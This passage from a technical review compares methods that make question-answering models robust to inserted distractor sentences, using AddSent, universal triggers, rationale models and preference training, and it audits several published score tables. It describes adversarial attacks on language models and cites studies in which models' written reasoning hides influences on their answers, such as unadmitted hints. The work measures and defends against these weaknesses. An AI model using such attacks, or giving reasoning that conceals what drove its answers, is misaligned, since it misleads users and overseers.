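The standard score falls because the main model learns little from easy questions, which make up much of an ordinary benchmark. In the case where the main model gets an easy question wrong, the combined prediction is already 93% in favour of the right candidate, so training corrects the main model only about an eighth as strongly as usual. The main model answers alone at test time, without the combined prediction to correct its error.

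Clark and colleagues acknowledge that the model learns less from easy questions, which they compare to having less training data. They also attribute the lower standard score to a simpler cause, the loss of a shortcut that helped on ordinary questions. More training could fix the weak learning, but it could not restore the benefit of a shortcut the model no longer uses.

### The cost on SQuAD

For SQuAD, Clark and colleagues gave the bias-only model only a count of the words each sentence shares with the question, with rarer words weighted more heavily. A filtered version excluded pronouns and numbers because AddSent's distractors never repeat the ones in the question. The main model was an updated BiDAF, and all scores are F1.

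| Training | SQuAD | AddSent | AddOneSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.6 | 42.5 | 53.9 |
| Product of experts, all words | 78.2 | 44.4 | 55.7 |
| Product of experts, filtered | 78.6 | 47.2 | 57.7 |
| Learned-Mixin +H, all words | 74.1 | 48.3 | 58.3 |
| Learned-Mixin +H, filtered | 75.9 | 51.8 | 60.7 |

Learned-Mixin +H is a variant that adjusts the weight of the bias-only model for each question. It replaces b in the formula with b raised to the power g, where the main model computes g from the question and paragraph. Without the "+H" penalty, the main model can set g close to zero and keep using the shortcut. This happened on SQuAD, where g averaged 0.13 and the scores barely changed. The penalty discourages this, and it raised the average g to 5.16.

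The variable weight matters when the main model can detect that the shortcut is unreliable. Clark and colleagues created such a case with artificial clues in a three-way inference task. Under the plain product of experts, the main model learned to cancel out the bias-only model and became biased against the label suggested by the clue, giving it a probability of only 22.5%. An unbiased model would have given it about 33%, and the main model gave it 34.5% when trained with a variable weight.

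The trade-off on SQuAD looks better when the bias-only model closely matches the attack. Both methods gained about two points on AddSent for every point lost on SQuAD with the filtered version, but lost more on SQuAD than they gained on AddSent with all words. The filter relies on knowledge of how the distractors were made, so AddSent is not a true held-out attack for the filtered models. Clark and colleagues also used the test set to choose the penalty strength, which makes the Learned-Mixin +H results optimistic.

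Data augmentation did much better against this attack and reduced accuracy on SQuAD less, though Wang and Bansal trained on distractors much like those in the test.

Standard accuracy did not always fall this much. In another experiment, Clark and colleagues removed all questions about places from the training set of TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, and tested the model on place questions. The bias-only model saw only what type of name each word belonged to. The product of experts raised exact match from 41.2 to 44.4 on the place questions and from 59.3 to 60.0 on ordinary questions. When the researchers removed questions about people instead, the method raised exact match by 0.9 points on those questions and lowered it by less than 0.1 on ordinary ones.

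### Confidence regularization

Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, tried to keep the lesson from easy examples while discouraging overconfidence in the shortcut. Their method, confidence regularization, has three steps:

1. Train one model normally (the teacher) and a bias-only model.
2. For each training example, let β be the probability that the bias-only model gives the correct label. Soften the teacher's probabilities t by replacing each with t^(1−β), then divide by their sum.
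3. Train the main model to reproduce these softened probabilities.

On the easy question above, β is 0.95. If the teacher gives the right answer a probability of 0.99, the softened target is 0.56. If the main model gives it 0.40, training still pushes the model toward the right answer, about twice as strongly as the product of experts does. The push stops once the model reaches 0.56, so training does not drive the model to high confidence on a question that the shortcut can answer. On the hard question, where β is 0.05, the target stays at about 0.99.

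The three tasks in the study are natural language inference, checking a claim against evidence, and recognising whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. None of them is question answering. The table shows accuracy for BERT-base. The tests marked "shortcut fails" use examples in which word overlap, or the wording of the claim, no longer indicates the answer.

| Task and test | Ordinary | Product of experts | Confidence regularization |
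|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, standard | 84.6 | 83.0 | 84.7 |
| Inference, shortcut fails | 61.1 | 69.2 | 69.1 |
| Claims, standard | 85.8 | 83.3 | 86.4 |
| Claims, shortcut fails | 57.9 | 61.7 | 60.5 |
| Quora duplicates, standard | 88.4 | 80.8 | 85.0 |
| Non-duplicates, shortcut fails | 9.8 | 49.9 | 19.8 |

Confidence regularization matched the product of experts' gain on inference without lowering standard accuracy, and it kept most of the gain on claims. It did much worse on the Quora questions, where it lost 3.4 points on ordinary duplicates and still got four out of five misleading non-duplicates wrong. The product of experts did better on those non-duplicates, but its accuracy on duplicates in the same test fell from 96.9% to 71.0%.

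Utama and colleagues attribute the difference to how common the shortcut is. Their bias-only model gave the correct label a probability above 0.8 on 53% of the Quora training examples, compared with 12% of the inference examples. Softening so many targets leaves the main model with few clear examples to learn from.

SQuAD could present the same difficulty, since word overlap points to the right sentence for most of its questions. Clark and colleagues' bias-only model for SQuAD would not work well here either, because it gives every word in a sentence the same score. In a 20-word sentence, the correct starting word could receive at most 0.05, so β would be close to zero and the targets would hardly change. A developer would need a bias-only model that picks out individual words, but might then find that too many questions count as easy.

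### Counterfactual Variable Control

*Counterfactual Variable Control for Robust and Interpretable Question Answering* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2020) builds the shortcut into the model as a separate branch. The paper begins with a failure on DREAM, a set of multiple-choice questions about dialogues. Removing the question from the input lowered BERT-base's accuracy by less than five points, because the model could often choose an option by matching its words with the dialogue.

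Their model has a reasoning branch that receives the complete input and one or more shortcut branches that receive only part of it. For SQuAD, one shortcut branch receives the question without its nouns and names, and another receives it without its verbs and adverbs. Training multiplies the branches' probabilities, much as in a product of experts, so the loss falls most when the reasoning branch learns what the shortcut branches cannot provide.

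The name comes from a subtraction at answer time. The model makes its normal prediction, then a counterfactual one in which the reasoning branch has seen nothing, and subtracts the second from the first. With one shortcut branch, the score for each candidate is

r × s − c × s

where r is the reasoning branch's probability, s is the shortcut branch's, and c is a constant that stands in for a reasoning branch without input. Suppose the right answer has r = 0.6 and s = 0.2, while a distractor has r = 0.4 and s = 0.8. The product alone favours the distractor, 0.32 to 0.12. With c = 0.5, subtraction changes the scores to −0.08 and 0.02, so the right answer wins. With c = 0.2, the distractor would still win, 0.16 to 0.08. A small additional network therefore learns to set c for each question.

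In a second variant, the shortcut branches also receive no input at answer time. The same amount is then subtracted from every candidate's score, which leaves their order unchanged. The final answer is therefore the reasoning branch's top-ranked candidate, so any robustness comes from the training.

The next table shows F1 for both variants. Yu and colleagues added the AddVerb attack, in which distractors change the verb instead of a name or date. For the question of which city Tesla moved to in 1880, the distractor could be "Tesla left the city of Chicago in 1880."

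| Model | SQuAD | AddSent | AddOneSent | AddVerb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, ordinary | 88.4 | 49.9 | 59.7 | 44.6 |
| BERT-base, subtraction | 87.2 | 55.7 | 65.3 | 51.3 |
| BERT-base, reasoning branch alone | 86.6 | 56.3 | 66.2 | 51.5 |
| BERT-large, ordinary | 90.6 | 60.2 | 70.0 | 50.0 |
| BERT-large, subtraction | 90.2 | 62.6 | 72.4 | 52.5 |
| BERT-large, reasoning branch alone | 89.4 | 62.6 | 71.8 | 54.1 |

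On BERT-base, using the reasoning branch alone raised scores by six to seven points under each attack and lowered the SQuAD score by 1.8 points. Subtraction lowered the SQuAD score less but also helped less under attack. Yu and colleagues suggest that this is because the small network learned c from ordinary questions.

A larger model would have been the better choice for someone mainly worried about AddSent. BERT-large with ordinary training beat both robust versions of BERT-base on SQuAD, AddSent and AddOneSent, and did slightly worse only on AddVerb. The method still helped BERT-large, but only by two to four points. QAInformax, an earlier method that also changes the training objective, scored 88.6 on SQuAD and 54.5 on AddSent with BERT-base, so it achieved most of the AddSent gain without lowering the SQuAD score.

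Protection also depended on which shortcut the developer had identified. When Yu and colleagues removed the branch that does not see verbs, the AddVerb score fell from 51.5 to 42.1, below ordinary BERT-base, while the AddSent score rose slightly to 57.7. A developer who tested only on AddSent would have concluded that the branch was unnecessary.

Averaged over the SQuAD attacks, Counterfactual Variable Control gained 6.6 points and the product of experts gained 4.1. However, the product of experts had only one shortcut branch in that comparison, so part of its disadvantage may come from not covering verbs. Yu and colleagues also took some of the ordinary scores from another paper and used the development or test sets to decide how long to train, so differences of about one point are not reliable.

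### Recognising questions without an answer

Developers usually train extractive models to recognise unanswerable questions by treating a special marker at the start of the input as the answer. Tran and Kretchmar (2024), in *Towards Robust Extractive Question Answering Models*, argue that this is misleading, since an unanswerable question has no answer anywhere in the input.

Their loss has two parts. One trains the model to treat every position in the input as equally likely to start or end an answer when the question is unanswerable. The other trains it to decide separately for each word whether an answer starts or ends there. The model declines to answer if even the best span has a negative score. They also added a made-up second answer to about 20% of the answerable questions, because a model that has only seen one answer per question may use that as a shortcut.

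They trained BERT, RoBERTa and SpanBERT on SQuAD 2.0 and attacked the answerable questions with a version of AddOneSent and with Negation, which inserts "not" into a statement that otherwise repeats the question, as in water "found to the not east". The table shows average F1 for the three models.

| Training | Answerable | Unanswerable | AddOneSent | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual loss | 83.3 | 76.1 | 55.4 | 29.7 |
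| New loss | 80.7 | 79.7 | 52.5 | 26.3 |
| New loss and second answers | 78.4 | 81.1 | 68.5 | 62.0 |

Tran and Kretchmar report that the full method maintains in-distribution performance. The average over answerable and unanswerable questions stayed at about 80 because a gain of 5.0 points on unanswerable questions offset a loss of 4.9 on answerable ones. A user whose questions nearly always have answers would notice the loss.

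With the new loss alone, the models scored about three points lower under each attack than with the usual loss. Their robustness improved only when the second answers were added. The new loss did improve recognition of unanswerable questions that were not written to resemble answerable ones, raising F1 from 47.3 to 61.7.

The unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 may cause part of the weakness, because crowdworkers wrote them to look like answerable ones. Models trained on them tend to decline to answer when a distractor contradicts the question, even though the answer is still in the paragraph. Models trained with the usual loss on data with more natural unanswerable questions scored 86.2 on answerable questions and 65.5 under AddOneSent, both better than with SQuAD 2.0. However, they scored only 27.4 on SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions.

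### Preference training

Chatbot developers also change the training objective, but to make answers more useful and truthful. This too can lower question answering scores. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, turned the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They first trained it on answers written by people, then trained a reward model to predict which of several answers people would prefer, and finally trained the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

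The last step lowered performance on SQuAD, DROP, a commonsense test and translation from French, which Ouyang and colleagues call an "alignment tax". They greatly reduced it by mixing in updates that train the model to predict text from its original training data, and people liked the resulting answers just as much.

InstructGPT also made up information less often than GPT-3 on tasks that should use only the input, such as summarising or answering from a passage (21% of the time, compared with 41%). It still sometimes failed to notice a false premise in the user's instructions. For a service that answers from documents, halving the rate of invented facts could easily be worth some loss on SQuAD.

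Preference training can lower F1 without making more answers wrong, because F1 penalizes extra words. If the reference answer is "gravity" and a chatbot replies "Precipitation falls because of gravity", only one of its five words matches, so F1 is 0.33. A fair comparison would either have people or a checked automatic judge decide whether each answer is correct, or instruct both models to give the shortest possible answer.

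GPT-3 dates from 2020, and both base models and preference training have changed since, so the 2022 result is a reason to test a current model for this loss of standard accuracy, but it does not show how large the loss would be. Where a developer publishes a model both before and after preference training, an evaluator can run both versions on the same questions, with and without distractors. This would also show whether preference training affects robustness, which standard scores do not measure.

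## Answering by matching parts of the question to the text

The training objectives above discourage shortcuts but don't otherwise restrict how a model reaches its answer. Chen and Durrett's model must split the question into parts, match each part to a phrase in the text, and look for the answer near the phrase that matches the question word. It should then choose a sentence about Super Bowl 50 over a distractor about the Champ Bowl, because one part of the question has no good match in the distractor. Chen and Durrett trained the model only on ordinary SQuAD, so its training data contained no distractors, though they clearly designed it with AddSent in mind.

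### Turning both texts into graphs

A program called a semantic role labeller first finds each sentence's predicates, which are mostly verbs, and their arguments, the phrases that state who did what, when and where. In "What day was Super Bowl 50 played on?", the predicate is "played" and its arguments are "what day" and "Super Bowl 50". Each predicate and argument becomes a node in a graph, and an edge joins each predicate to each of its arguments.

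The passage also has a graph, with edges between sentences. A second program finds phrases that refer to the same thing (coreference), and the model adds an edge between them. If one sentence introduces Super Bowl 50 and a later one says "the game was played on February 7, 2016", an edge joins "Super Bowl 50" to "the game". When a long argument contains a predicate of its own, the model drops the argument and joins the two predicates directly.

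The model then aligns every question node with exactly one passage node. Several question nodes may share a passage node.

### Scoring an alignment

BERT reads the question and the passage together and produces a vector, or list of numbers, for each word. The model combines the vectors of the words in a node into a single vector. The score S of a question node and a passage node is the dot product of their vectors, which multiplies them number by number and adds up the results. An alignment's total score is the sum over the m question nodes:

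f(a) = S(q₁, c₁) + S(q₂, c₂) + … + S(qₘ, cₘ)

Here qᵢ is a question node and cᵢ is the passage node that alignment a gives it.

The following table shows this for the Super Bowl question when the passage includes a distractor about the Champ Bowl. The phrases come from Chen and Durrett's example, but the scores are invented.

| Question node | Match for the true answer | Score | Match in the distractor | Score |
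|---|---|---|---|---|
| "what day" | "on February 7, 2016" | 5 | "on the day of August 18, 1991" | 7 |
| "played" | "played" | 8 | "played" | 8 |
| "Super Bowl 50" | "Super Bowl 50" | 9 | "The Champ Bowl" | 5 |
| Total | | 22 | | 20 |

The distractor would score higher on the match for "what day" alone, 7 to 5, but the true answer has the higher total because "Super Bowl 50" matches "The Champ Bowl" poorly.

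But a mixed alignment, with the date from the distractor and "Super Bowl 50" from the true text, would score higher than either, at 7 + 8 + 9 = 24, and the model would answer with the wrong date. A locality limit prevents this by requiring that if an edge joins two question nodes, their matches in the passage are at most three steps apart. "Super Bowl 50" is two steps from the true "played", through "the game", but no path connects it to the distractor. Without the limit, the model would choose the best match for each question node separately and could never use the other parts of the question to correct the choice of date.

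There are too many possible alignments to check them all, so the model uses beam search. It starts with the 20 best-scoring pairs of nodes, extends each partial alignment with more pairs that respect the limit, and keeps the 20 best at every step until it has aligned the whole question. The search is fast but can miss the highest-scoring alignment.

The phrase that matches the question word often differs slightly from the answer. For example, "On February 7, 2016" has the extra word "On", and other phrases contain only part of the answer. A second BERT model, an ordinary question answering model, therefore extracts the answer from the whole sentence around the phrase.

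### Training without labelled alignments

SQuAD marks the correct answer but not which phrase matches which part of the question, so Chen and Durrett construct the missing labels with a rule. They first align the question word with a passage node that contains the answer, then run the same search with Jaccard similarity as the score. This is the number of words two phrases share divided by the number of distinct words in both. "Super Bowl 50" and "The Champ Bowl" share one word out of five, so their similarity is 0.2. If a question node shares no word with any passage node, the model fills in the match it currently scores highest.

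These labels rely on word overlap, the same cue that AddSent exploits. The labeling rule starts from the known answer, which reduces the risk, but a model trained on these labels may still learn to rely too much on repeated words.

Training begins with each node separately, then moves to whole alignments with a structured hinge loss:

loss = max(0, max over a of [f(a) + H(a, a*)] − f(a*))

Here a* is the constructed alignment, and H counts the question nodes that another alignment a places differently. The loss is zero only if a* beats every permitted alternative by at least one point per differing node. Suppose the invented scores above arose in training and no other alignment produced a larger loss. a* would lead the distractor by 2 points, but they differ on three nodes, so the lead would need to be at least 3. The loss would be 20 + 3 − 22 = 1, and training would keep widening the lead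 even though the model already prefers the right answer.

### What each step costs

Chen and Durrett also tested versions of the model with one step removed. The table shows F1 on questions that have a question word and that the labeller could parse. The two adversarial columns include only questions with a distractor.

| Model | SQuAD | AddSent | AddOneSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 87.8 | 39.2 | 52.6 |
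| Each node aligned separately | 85.2 | 46.8 | 59.6 |
| Full alignment model | 84.5 | 50.5 | 62.8 |
| Full model, answer taken from the matched phrase alone | 81.8 | 46.7 | 59.2 |

The full model lost 3.3 points on SQuAD and gained 11.3 on AddSent. Most of both changes came from the simplest part, which aligns the question word on its own and passes the surrounding sentence to the second BERT model. This lost 2.6 points on SQuAD and gained 7.6 on AddSent. Aligning the parts jointly lost another 0.7 and gained another 3.7, a larger gain for each point lost. Chen and Durrett explain that joint alignment is rarely needed on ordinary SQuAD, since matching the question word alone finds the answer for more than 80% of questions.

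In the last row, the answer must come from the phrase that the alignment picked. This makes the answer easier to trace, but it lowered the score on all three tests.

The model in an earlier draft of the paper used only matched phrases and scored 81.1 on SQuAD and 42.2 on AddSent. It lost 6.7 points on SQuAD, about twice as many as the published model, and was also less robust. At least half of the accuracy loss that first seemed necessary for robustness was therefore avoidable.

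The BERT scores in the table may belong to a different set of questions. Chen and Durrett also compared the models on all questions, using ordinary BERT for those the alignment model cannot handle. On this larger set, the alignment model's score on altered AddSent questions fell from 50.5 to 47.1. But BERT's scores on all three tests are identical in both comparisons, so they probably describe only one of the two sets. On the larger set, the alignment model's gain on altered AddSent questions is 7.9 points instead of 11.3, and its loss on SQuAD is 3.1. Both the gain and the loss remain in either comparison, but the size of the gain is uncertain by several points.

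### Trigger attacks and unfamiliar texts

Chen and Durrett also tried universal triggers, which are short, usually ungrammatical word sequences that an attacker can insert into any passage to make a model return an answer from the inserted words. Each type of question has its own trigger. The scores are F1.

| Question type | BERT, ordinary | BERT, trigger | Alignment, ordinary | Alignment, trigger |
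|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who | 87.1 | 78.5 | 84.7 | 82.7 |
| Why | 76.5 | 59.7 | 75.1 | 71.3 |
| When | 90.3 | 80.9 | 88.4 | 82.8 |
| Where | 84.1 | 75.8 | 83.6 | 81.4 |

The alignment model scored 0.5 to 2.4 points lower on ordinary questions and 1.9 to 11.6 points higher when a trigger was present. Chen and Durrett suggest that the random words in triggers align poorly with the question. An attacker who knew about the alignment step could look for triggers that align well. AddSent has the same limitation because its distractors predate the model, so neither test measures how well the model would withstand an attack aimed at it.

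The next table covers four datasets whose texts or questions differ from SQuAD's, again with F1 scores and no further training.

| Dataset | Texts | BERT | Nodes aligned separately | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Wikipedia | 59.4 | 62.3 | 61.5 |
| NewsQA | News | 48.5 | 47.1 | 48.1 |
| BioASQ | Biomedical research | 52.4 | 52.1 | 53.4 |
| TextbookQA | School textbooks | 25.3 | 34.6 | 38.4 |

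TextbookQA accounts for most of the average gain of 4 points. Without it, the gain is 0.9 points, and on NewsQA the model was 0.4 points worse than BERT. It is unclear which questions BERT's scores cover, so differences this small are weak evidence of which model is better.

Still, a model that scores three points lower on SQuAD would normally score lower on other datasets too, judging by the trend Awadalla and colleagues found. The alignment model roughly matched the comparison model on three datasets and did far better on the fourth, which suggests some effective robustness.

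### Auditing the published comparison

Chen and Durrett compare their model with three earlier ones and write that "we trade some in-distribution performance to improve the model's robustness". The AddSent and AddOneSent scores in this comparison include questions without a distractor.

Several of the printed gaps are wrong. The gap for R.M-Reader, a successor to the Mnemonic Reader, is printed as 31.1 points on AddSent, but the scores in its row are 86.6 and 58.5, a difference of 28.1. *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* gives the correct figure. Both gaps for ordinary BERT are one point larger than the differences between the scores in its row.

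The standard scores are also inconsistent. Jia and Liang used development questions, so a gap should be measured from the development score. But *Reinforced Mnemonic Reader for Machine Reading Comprehension* (2017) reports R.M-Reader's 86.6 as a score on SQuAD's hidden test set, and the 83.5 given for KAR, the model that uses WordNet, is also a test score. The table instead uses the development scores from *Explicit Utilization of General Knowledge in Machine Reading Comprehension* (Wang and Jiang, 2018), which are 86.3 for R.M-Reader and 84.9 for KAR.

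| Model | SQuAD | AddSent | AddOneSent | AddSent gap, printed | AddSent gap, corrected | AddOneSent gap, printed | AddOneSent gap, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R.M-Reader | 86.3 | 58.5 | 67.0 | 31.1 | 27.8 | 19.6 | 19.3 |
| KAR | 84.9 | 60.1 | 72.3 | 23.4 | 24.8 | 11.2 | 12.6 |
| BERT-large with embedding noise | 92.4 | 63.5 | 72.5 | 28.9 | 28.9 | 19.9 | 19.9 |
| Ordinary BERT-base | 87.8 | 61.8 | 70.4 | 27.0 | 26.0 | 18.4 | 17.4 |
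| Alignment model | 84.7 | 65.8 | 72.8 | 18.9 | 18.9 | 11.9 | 11.9 |

Chen and Durrett claim that their model has the smallest gap on both adversarial tests. In their table, however, KAR has a smaller gap on AddOneSent, 11.2 against their model's 11.9. If one uses KAR's development score, its gap is 12.6 and the claim holds.

The alignment model scores 7.7 points lower than BERT-large on SQuAD and only 2.3 points higher on AddSent, but it uses the smaller BERT-base. BERT-large's SQuAD score of 92.4 also came after training on extra unlabelled questions. With the same kind of training, BERT-base reached 90.2, which is 5.5 points above the alignment model. There is no published AddSent score for that version of BERT-base, so the AddSent difference between models of equal size is unknown.

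Ordinary BERT-base is the fairest comparison in the table. The alignment model scored 3.1 points lower than BERT-base on SQuAD, but 4.0 points higher on AddSent and 2.4 higher on AddOneSent. The gains look small because the adversarial sets also include unaltered questions. If those questions are about as easy as the rest of SQuAD, BERT's scores imply that they make up nearly half of the mixed AddSent set. When every question had a distractor, the gains were 7.9 points on AddSent and 7.5 on AddOneSent.

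Comparisons with the other studies may not be valid. Chen and Durrett's ordinary BERT-base scored 61.8 on AddSent, slightly more than the ordinary BERT-large models of Yu and colleagues and of *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training*. It also scored twelve points more than Yu and colleagues' BERT-base, although the two were within a point of each other on SQuAD. Random variation between training runs is unlikely to explain the twelve-point gap. Chen and Durrett may have averaged over the versions of each question instead of taking the worst, or counted more unaltered questions. Either would give their alignment model an unfair advantage over the three earlier models, and its 2.3-point lead over BERT-large could disappear.

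KAR's explicit structure improved its standard score, so it deserves more attention than its place in the table suggests. Wang and Jiang look up how words in the passage and the question are related in WordNet, following chains of up to three relations. For example, "facilitate" is a synonym of "help", and "Brooklyn" is a kind of "borough". KAR uses these links to decide which words to compare. Replacing this step with standard methods lowered the score by 4.2 points on SQuAD, 7.8 on AddSent and 9.1 on AddOneSent. The benefit on SQuAD might not carry over to a newer model, because KAR uses older components than BERT, which may already have learned many of these relations from its training text.

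### How much the alignment scores explain

A user can see from the scores why one answer beat another. In the invented example, the true answer scored 2 points lower than the other answer on "what day", the same on "played" and 4 points higher on "Super Bowl 50", so it won because of the match on the name. Chen and Durrett call this stage faithful by construction, since the model chooses the alignment by adding up these scores.

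The alignment scores can help with errors. In one AddOneSent case, the model aligned "Luther's 95 Theses" with "Jeff Dean". It was very confident in the match between the verbs, and the locality limit then left nothing suitable nearby to match with "Luther's 95 Theses". In all of the paper's examples, the wrong alignment contained at least one clearly low score. The examples also showed that the model is overconfident when verbs match. Besides forbidding a type of match, an operator can use the scores to reject doubtful answers.

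The individual scores may not be faithful, because BERT processes the entire question and passage before it produces any vector. The vector for "what day" can therefore contain information about Super Bowl 50, and evidently it does. Aligning the question word alone finds the phrase with the answer in 85.8% of ordinary questions, but "what day" cannot identify the right date in a passage with several dates unless its vector also contains information from the rest of the question.

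A high score for "what day" and "August 18, 1991" might reflect word overlap elsewhere in the sentence, so reading it as evidence about the date alone would be a misunderstanding of the model. Chen and Durrett acknowledge that BERT can use interactions that aren't visible in the scores, and propose training that compares the parts more strictly. One could measure the problem by changing "Champ Bowl" to "Super Bowl" in a distractor and checking whether the scores of the other pairs stay the same.

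The alignment scores also don't show how the second BERT model picks the final answer from a whole sentence. The paper doesn't test whether people can use the scores to recognise wrong answers, either.

### Models that must select a rationale first

A stricter design, the rationale model, has two stages. The rationalizer selects some sentences or words from the text, called the rationale, and the predictor answers the question using only those. If the rationalizer leaves out a distractor, the predictor cannot base its answer on it.

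In *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2022) compared two such designs, VIB and SPECTRA, with an ordinary BERT that reads the whole text. (This is not the Chen behind the alignment model.) They inserted a misleading sentence at the start or end of each text and averaged the results. Each cell gives the score before and after the attack, measured in F1 for SQuAD and accuracy for the rest.

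| Task | Ordinary BERT | VIB | SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (checking claims) | 90.7 → 77.9 | 87.8 → 82.6 | 84.0 → 76.5 |
| MultiRC (yes/no questions) | 70.7 → 63.0 | 65.4 → 63.6 | 63.8 → 63.3 |
| SQuAD | 87.2 → 59.1 | 77.1 → 56.5 | 65.5 → 45.5 |
| Beer reviews | 93.8 → 59.5 | 93.8 → 88.0 | 95.4 → 89.7 |
| Hotel reviews | 99.5 → 79.3 | 94.0 → 59.3 | 94.5 → 51.3 |

Chen and colleagues judge robustness by how much a model's score drops under attack, and find the rationale models generally more robust on four of the five tasks. This measure is misleading on SQuAD, where VIB's score dropped 7.5 points less than ordinary BERT's but was 10.1 points lower without the attack and still 2.6 points lower with it. SPECTRA did even worse. Someone using either rationale model on SQuAD would have given up accuracy for an explanation without gaining robustness.

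The trade was better on FEVER, where VIB lost 2.9 points without the attack and gained 4.7 under it. On beer reviews, accuracy under attack improved with no loss of standard accuracy. On hotel reviews, both rationale models were worse with and without the attack. The hotel attack added a remark describing something irrelevant, such as a car, with an adjective that contradicted the review. When the adjective was "dirty" or "clean", VIB included it in the rationale 98.5% of the time.

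VIB's score on SQuAD fell from 72.1 to 40.9 when the distractor was moved from the end to the start. Chen and Durrett's AddSent and AddOneSent results cover only distractors at the end, so their model might have a similar weakness that these results don't show.

Training the rationalizer on the correct rationale restored most of VIB's standard accuracy on SQuAD, raising its score on ordinary questions from 77.1 to 86.5, but its score under attack stayed at 56.5. This may be because Chen and colleagues rewarded the rationalizer for including the evidence but didn't train it to exclude other text. On FEVER, the supervised rationalizer usually found the right evidence, but in 77% of cases it also selected the misleading sentence, compared with 34% for unsupervised VIB.

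They then added two random Wikipedia sentences to each training text and trained the rationalizer not to select them. On FEVER, this raised the supervised model's accuracy under attack from 81.4% to 86.1% and lowered its accuracy without an attack by 0.2 points. Compared with ordinary BERT, the model was 0.7 points less accurate on unaltered claims and 8.2 points more accurate on attacked ones, a much better trade-off than plain VIB's. They did not try this on SQuAD. The FEVER result suggests that random, irrelevant text can be useful in training when a model explicitly learns to exclude it.

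An attack can also change a model's explanation without changing its answer. *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models* (2024) did this to rationale models by inserting words that made them select different evidence. Neither training on human rationales nor adversarial training of the predictions prevented the attack. An evaluator who checks only the answers would miss it, and so would a user who relies on the highlighted text to decide whether to trust an answer.

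### Faithful reasoning in language models

Language models can explain an answer by writing out their reasoning first, a method known as chain-of-thought. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that in leading models of the time, the written reasoning did not always match the process that produced the answer, even when prompts were not designed to cause a mismatch. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful, but not fully.

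*Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much accuracy a model loses when it is trained to reason more faithfully. The method resembles a rationale model. The model under training writes its reasoning, and a program cuts it off after 25%, 50% and 75% of its length. Three other models, the listeners, continue the reasoning from each cut and give their own answers. The first model is rewarded each time a listener gives the same answer as it did, correct or not.

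They trained two 14-billion-parameter models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-reasoning-plus, on 1,250 questions and tested them on four sets of reasoning problems. To measure faithfulness, they added a hint such as "I think the answer is Option A". When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model mentioned the hint as the reason. The table averages the published scores over the four sets.

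| Training | Qwen3 accuracy | Qwen3 admits hint | Phi-4 accuracy | Phi-4 admits hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3 | 65.9 | 51.5 | 56.7 |
| Correct answers only | 54.0 | 63.6 | 54.6 | 55.3 |
| Listener agreement only | 48.1 | 69.9 | 49.3 | 60.4 |
| Both, in one reward | 49.8 | 63.7 | 50.6 | 56.3 |
| REMUL (both, separately) | 53.0 | 68.4 | 53.0 | 59.2 |
| Admitting hints | 46.4 | 78.4 | 47.4 | 65.6 |

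Training for listener agreement alone lowered accuracy by 3.2 points for Qwen3 and 2.2 for Phi-4. Combining agreement and accuracy in one reward left each model less accurate and no more faithful than before training. REMUL, the method Sivakumaran and colleagues recommend, instead trains for agreement first and then fine-tunes a small set of added parameters on the final answers, without training on the text of the reasoning.

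REMUL beat the untrained models on both measures, but that comparison understates the loss in accuracy because REMUL also trains on correct answers. Compared with a fairer control, the model trained on correct answers alone, REMUL was about 1.0 points less accurate for Qwen3 and 1.5 for Phi-4, while the share of admitted hints was 4.8 and 3.9 points higher. The loss in accuracy is small for that gain, but the evidence is thin. Three of the four test sets have between 120 and 250 questions, so a few questions could shift the averages noticeably. The test also measures faithfulness narrowly, by checking whether an explanation contains certain words about the hint.

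Other studies differ on whether accuracy and faithful reasoning conflict. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a finding that rewarding only correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without changing accuracy. It also cites a comparison of twelve open models in which faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and depended more on training method than on size. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports some studies in which more accurate models were less faithful, and others in which models trained with rewards for correct answers were more faithful than models without reasoning training. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) found that higher accuracy did not necessarily come with more faithful reasoning.

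Part of the disagreement comes from comparing different things. Rewarding a model for correct answers can make it less faithful than it was before but still more faithful than a model that never learned to reason at length. The measures of faithfulness also differ. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes four common tests: asking for the answer before the reasoning, inserting a mistake into the reasoning, rewording it, and replacing it with meaningless filler. Each test detects a different failure, so a model can pass one and fail another.

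These studies mostly use logic puzzles and similar problems, so they don't show how much accuracy a model loses at answering questions from documents when it is trained for faithfulness. A developer could measure the tradeoff on the documents that matter to them by running the ordinary benchmark and a test of faithfulness before and after training. The test uses questions that the model can answer only from the supplied text. The developer notes which sentence the model's stated reasoning relies on, then changes the fact in that sentence. If the answer stays the same, the stated reasoning probably did not determine it.

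## Constraints, abstention and filtering at answer time

An operator who cannot retrain a model can still control which of its answers reach the user. The system can reject answers based on a bad match, decline questions when its confidence is low, limit how much any one retrieved passage can influence the answer, or reason for longer before answering. These controls leave questions unanswered, use more computing time or lower standard accuracy, and these drawbacks are easy to miss when a study reports only the accuracy of the remaining answers.

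### Requiring names to match

Chen and Durrett found that when AddSent and AddOneSent questions fooled their alignment model, it had typically matched a name in the question to a different name in the distractor. They therefore added a hard entity match, a rule that a part of the question containing named entities may align only with a phrase containing exactly the same entities. If the rule permits no alignment, the model declines to answer.

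With this rule, the model answered only 60% of the questions and scored 71.4 F1 on those, a gain of 8.6 points. This implies a starting score of 62.8, which is the alignment model's score on altered AddOneSent questions, so the test probably used those.

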